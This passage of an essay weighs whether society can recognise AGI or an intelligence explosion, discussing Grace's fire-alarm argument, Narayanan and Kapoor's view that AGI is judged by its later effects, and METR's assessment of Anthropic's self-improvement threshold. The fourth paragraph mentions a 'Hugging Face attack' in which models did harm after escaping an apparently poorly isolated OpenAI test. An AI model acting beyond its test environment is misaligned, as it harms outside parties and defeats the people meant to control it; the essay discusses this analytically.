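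The events of 2026 support her on this. Company heads' talk of a singularity is weak evidence, since they may be boasting rather than expressing fear. The public warning about an intelligence explosion from Chan, Winter and their co-authors is stronger evidence, because they gave it without any single event that everybody accepted as proof. Grace also suggests that an alarm can help by giving cautious people objective evidence to point to, and METR's assessment of Anthropic provided some. But she admits that the usual process may not be adequate, and the growth in concern in 2026 does not show that it was fast enough.

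### A milestone without immediate effects

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a moment to recognise. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion nobody could miss and which changed world politics at once. AGI has no agreed threshold, and its effects depend on how firms, laws and workers adapt, which took decades for electricity and computers. They conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only once they know what it led to. At least if the term is meant to describe effects, that makes "this is AGI" what Danto called a narrative sentence, one that describes an event in terms of later events.

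Musk's announcement in November is a fair test, and it seems to support them. He called the proof the work of superintelligence, but this caused no visible change in business or daily life. A declaration would have had real force under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Why there is no AGI*, the blogger natlikethat reports that OpenAI's board used to have the right to declare AGI and so end Microsoft's rights to its technology. The companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032 when they rewrote their deal in April 2026.

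Particular abilities can still have immediate effects. The Hugging Face attack did harm without decades of adoption, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep capable systems from gaining power. They could answer that OpenAI had not isolated its test properly, as Crowcroft said. In that case the models' power came from their surroundings, but the people responsible for those surroundings had failed to control them.

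Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception to their argument, for recursive self-improvement. They expect bottlenecks to slow it, but they accept that they could be wrong and that it might have sudden effects, so they want early-warning systems for it.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a society could choose a warning sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and practise responding to it, since people respond to fire alarms partly because schools hold fire drills. Anthropic's test of whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress comes close to this, because the company chose a numerical threshold beforehand. However, METR's estimate was too uncertain to settle whether that threshold had been reached.
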